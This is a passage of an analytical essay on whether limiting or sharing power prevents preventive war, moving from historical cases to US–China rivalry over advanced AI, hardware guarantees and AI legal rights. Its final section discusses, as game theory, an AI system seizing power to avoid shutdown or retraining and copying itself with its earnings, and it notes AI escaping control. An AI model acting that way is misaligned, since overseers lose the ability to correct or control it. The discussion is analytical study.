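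| West Germany, 1951 | The same rules for France, and fewer controls | American troops | Only with allies | Peace |
| Britain, around 1900 | Very little | None | Yes | Peace |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | A promise of no further demands | A promised guarantee that nobody carried out | No | Occupation within six months |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Fuel, money and promises | A promise to consult | Not reliably against Russia | Loss of Crimea in 2014, invasion in 2022 |
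| Libya, 2003 | An end to most sanctions | None | Not against NATO | Overthrow in 2011 |

Giving up power generally turned out better when the rival reciprocated by limiting its own power. Britain, Japan and France accepted such limits in return for American and German concessions, while Germany in 1938, Russia in 1994 and the Western powers in 2003 did not. But Britain got no such limit from the United States around 1900 and came to no harm. Money and promises seem to be poor substitutes, since a state can accept them and still be unable to resist a later attack.

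Outside guarantees explain less than Walter's work on civil wars might suggest. Of the three parties that did well, only West Germany had one. A guarantee may matter mainly when a party cannot protect itself, and then only if the guarantor will carry it out. American troops were already stationed in West Germany, so an attack on the country would also have been an attack on them, whereas Czechoslovakia and Ukraine had only written promises.

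Whether the size of the concession matters is harder to judge. Czechoslovakia gave up defenses it needed to survive, while Britain gave up positions it could do without. But the United States destroyed some of the most powerful warships in the world and remained secure, while Libya gave up only crates of equipment and was later attacked. The power a state keeps seems to matter more than how much it gives up. The United States and Britain could each still have fought off their rival, so the rival had little to gain by breaking its word.

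This could also mean that concessions had little to do with the outcomes. Czechoslovakia, Ukraine and Libya were much weaker than their opponents before they gave up anything, and they might have suffered anyway. Germany in 1938 wanted far more than the Sudetenland, whereas the United States in 1900 did not want to conquer Britain. The same concession would then end differently depending on whether the state receiving it was hostile or friendly.

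Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. A factor that is unrelated to the outcomes but present in three of the six cases has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three better outcomes exactly. A researcher who tried ten such factors would have a 40% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The risk of a false match is even higher because a researcher who already knows the outcomes can also adjust how the cases are classified. For example, the Washington treaty counts as a success if we look at Britain and a failure if we look at Japan.

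These are also cases that people remember, often because they ended dramatically, while quiet restraint is harder to find in the historical record. In the 1760s the French minister Étienne-François de Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to about two thirds the size of Britain's, so that Britain would not be tempted to attack first. Chadefaux thinks there are many more cases in which a state held back without a treaty. There may also be many small concessions that encouraged further demands without causing a war, and we don't know which group is larger.

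Records of what the other side thought are more useful than outcomes alone. The Japanese officers who advised Katō in 1921 wrote down why they preferred a limit to a race, so we know that the American offer influenced their decision. For Ukraine, we would need comparable Russian records from 1994 to 2022 showing whether weapons that Ukraine did not yet control would have deterred Russia's leaders.

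## Could limiting or sharing power prevent conflict over advanced AI?

In the cases so far, governments could count the battleships or missiles that would change the balance of power. Advanced AI might change it much more, and nobody can predict by how much. Several American companies aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Such systems could help a country design weapons, carry out cyberattacks and build even better AI, so a small lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage. If the United States were about to gain one, it would be a rising party, and China and Russia would be declining parties with a reason to act before that happened.

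Companies rather than the government are building these systems, but a rival may see little difference. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Would a rival attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would act to stop any state that tried to dominate the world through AI. The rivals would be at that state's mercy if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control of the AI. Rivals could start with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data, then move to cyberattacks on a data center's power and cooling, and finally to missile strikes. Building the data center underground would offer some protection but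 could take three to five times as long.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace, because no state would start a project it expected to lose. Debs and Monteiro's model works the same way when the other side can see a build-up. But data centers are easier to see than the purpose of the work inside them, so a rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to allow inspections and make clear in advance what they would attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

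Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, think AI is unlikely to cause a major war. In a 2025 article, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI might cause one, including preventive war. They concluded that the forces that restrained states in the past still apply. Leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear weapons make aggression very dangerous.

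*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) also considers war unlikely, but argues that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If this is right, the leading state would have to reassure its rivals both that it would not misuse its own AI and that it would not attack their AI projects.

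A decisive strategic advantage may not be possible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that AI could protect a country from nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its behavior at random and disconnect important systems from outside networks. Suppose the defender has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If these chances are independent, two warheads will get through on average, and the attacker has a 13% chance of stopping them all. A cyberattack that disabled every launcher at once would avoid this problem, but it would have to work the first time.

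*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that armed forces adapt to each other, which makes easy victories rare even for a perfect intelligence. To the extent that policymakers share this view, the paper predicts little preventive conflict. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that peace depends on what leaders believe about AI. The United States invaded Iraq over a nuclear program that did not exist, so a false belief that a rival was close to a decisive advantage might also start a war.

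### Why present behavior says little about the future

Even if the United States did not want to dominate its rivals, it would have trouble convincing them of that. Patell and Guest give two reasons. The first, which they call the power shift problem, includes Yoder's point that a rising state's good behavior today is little evidence of what it will do once it is stronger. Present costs are also a poor guide, since a loss of $100 billion might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had made ten times larger.

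The second is the type shift problem, which is that intentions may change. Voters may choose a more aggressive president, or the present leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach. A rival may go to war even if it thinks such a change is unlikely. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from war now and 100 from American domination. If the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage, the rival is better off attacking when it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a restrained American government will turn aggressive. This is true even if the rival is certain that the government is restrained now.

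### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest examine four ways in which the United States could accept a cost to demonstrate restraint.

| Signal | Example | When the state pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Making a public promise | Only if it breaks the promise |
| Sunk cost | Spending money on a military mobilization | Immediately, whatever it does later |
| Installment cost | Maintaining a base abroad | Over time, whatever it does later |
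| Reducible cost | Placing assets with a third party | Immediately, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word |

Like burning money, sunk and installment costs fail to build trust because an aggressive government would give up even more than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what an aggressive government would want to do later. If it would lose at least as much by breaking a promise as it could gain from domination, it would have no reason to break the promise. The rival could then rely on the promise even though it still would not know whether the government was aggressive.

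A damaged reputation is unlikely to do that much harm. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation.

The United States could offer a more concrete guarantee by keeping many of its AI chips in a third country that it did not control and using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might be strong enough to take them back by force, but it would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time.

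Deciding how much to put at risk is harder. The assets would have to be worth more than domination to deter an aggressive government, and giving up that much might be politically impossible. If the host returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could also wait until then to seek domination, though the delay would give its rival time to negotiate or improve its own AI.

Patell and Guest also suggest weaker measures that the United States could combine. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike.

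The details of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, in which case this definition would not cover it. New rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm a rival by making it seem that the United States was about to build some.

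### Can a state make domination impossible?

The United States would not need to prove its intentions if it could make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, such as designing new kinds of weapons. Or they might build systems that refuse to use those abilities to dominate another country, whoever gives the order.

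Developers cannot yet control AI systems this reliably, and users often get them to do things that their developers tried to prevent. A rival would also have to verify that the systems it knew about had the promised limits and that no secret systems existed. Ruling those out might require tracking large numbers of chips across the United States. Even after a successful inspection, anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could cheaply retrain it to ignore the limits.

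Another difficulty is that an AI system might refuse to design weapons but still discover a material or an engine that human engineers could use in one. To prevent this, developers would have to stop AI from helping with much valuable civilian research.

A system with limits might also help build a successor without them. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the limits. This would be very hard to achieve. It would also create new dangers if it worked, because developers need to be able to correct AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goals, and somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

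The United States could instead limit its weapons so that some work only after an enemy attacks and others switch off outside a fixed area. The area limit is simpler because the weapon only has to determine its location. A weapon that can't strike first would have to determine who had attacked whom, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. The limits would also have to cover most of the arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest.

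Another option is an automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts power to the United States' military data centers if it strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly let one participant's complaint bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But if a rival could trigger the switch with false evidence, it could disable the data centers just before attacking.

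### When a rival is unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to demonstrate to a rival that is certain the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to exploit it. Demonstrating restraint is more feasible if the rival has doubts. Suppose again that domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war now, so the rival attacks if it thinks domination is more than 10% likely. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of exploitation is no more than 10%.

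Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so. The United States then only has to lower the rival's estimate of the chance of exploitation to about 33%. Several weak measures together might be enough. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the measures also don't have to be permanent.

These doubts may fade as AI improves, so the United States would probably find it easier to reassure its rivals early. But its leaders may also see less reason to give anything up at that stage.

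### Agreeing not to build superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, want states to agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. They start by assuming, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

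If both assumptions are true, a state that races invites an attack from its rivals. It could avoid one if its rivals did not understand the danger, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could try to keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race, but then its own victory would be far from certain.

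The winner would face two further dangers. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it didn't, the people in charge of it might become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer to hold back if it could be sure that the others would too. That preference depends on how confident the state is that it could control the system it built. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, while winning the race is worth 5 if the state controls its system and 0 if it does not. The state will prefer restraint if it thinks its chance of keeping control is below 80%. A more confident state would race even if it were sure that its rivals would hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared dangers,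 such as AI systems with the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation.

The agreement would also need verification. Hendrycks and colleagues think armed forces want the abilities that a ban would cover, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognizable, for example through distinct hardware.

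Katzke and Futerman's view fits a single large government project better than a race between companies. Companies can sell early versions of the systems they hope to turn into superintelligence, so inspectors would have to decide when an ordinary product had become a forbidden one.

Slowing down without an agreement might not make war less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are unsure what their rivals can do. A slower race would lengthen that period. Miles Brundage replies that competition makes developers neglect safety and security, so a faster race increases the chance of a disaster.

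### Sharing control through chips

Special hardware might let states check each other's AI while exposing fewer secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could confirm that a company had used less than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model, without revealing the exact amount. It could also block forbidden work, under rules that the owner could not change without other states' approval.

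*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several ways to use such chips. States could limit how much computing power each uses for training. A leading state could share its best models by running them on a rival's sealed chips. The rival could then use the models privately but not copy or alter them, and the leader could not take them back. States could also give each other a veto by making the chips depend on licenses that the other side had to renew.

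A veto would be power sharing in the strict sense, because a state that broke the agreement could lose the use of its chips. It would also have a threat-enhancing effect. By refusing to renew the licenses in a crisis, a rival could shut down systems that the other country's economy or army depended on. A veto over new training runs would be safer, since existing systems would keep working, but it would be harder to build.

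Aarne and Petrie expect the leading state and its rivals to want different guarantees. The leader would rather promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear weapons and keep the other benefits of its lead. Its rivals have reason to demand limits on the lead itself while they still have military and economic leverage. If they wait until AI produces an unforeseen weapon, they may be too weak to demand anything.

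Limits on computing power would slow the leader but not stop it, because researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount. States that can make chips could also leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones, though this would take time, so others could respond. A hidden flaw in the sealed chips would be more dangerous, because a state that discovered it could ignore the rules while its rivals still had to follow them. The technology may also take several years to develop, which might be too long if AI advances quickly.

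### Talks between the United States and China

Any agreement to limit or share power over advanced AI would need both the United States and China. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This was a political statement, not a treaty. Even a binding rule of this kind would not limit how powerful either country's AI could become, so the main motive for preventive war would remain. It could still reduce the risk of a faulty AI system accidentally starting a nuclear war.

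### Would legal rights for AI systems help?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply similar reasoning to conflict between humans and AI systems. Humans may want to shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals they do not share, and the system may want to take power from humans to prevent this. Both sides would be better off if they left each other alone, but each has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein argued in 2024 that humans could reduce the danger by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harmed them.

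The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Each side receives the payoffs shown.

| Outcome | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 | 6 |
| It attacks a peaceful opponent | 5 | 5 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| It keeps the peace and the other attacks | 0 | 0 |

Without trade, humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. Property and contracts let the two sides trade for years, and an attack would end that trade. Each side should then keep the peace if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Salib and Goldstein think a promise merely not to harm AI systems would be less effective, because humans would gain little from keeping it.

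The argument is weaker if AI systems keep becoming more powerful. An AI system that could take the land and energy humans use might gain more by taking them than by trading, even though trade can benefit both sides when one is better at everything. In the example, it would attack a peaceful humanity if attacking became worth 7 instead of 5. The rights could also speed up the shift in power, because an AI system could use its earnings to buy more chips and make copies of itself.

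Humans would also have trouble making the rights credible. AI systems would have to rely on human courts to rule against humans and on human governments to enforce those rulings. A legislature could repeal the rights once AI systems owned enough property to make seizing it worthwhile. If the systems expected this, they would have a reason to act first.
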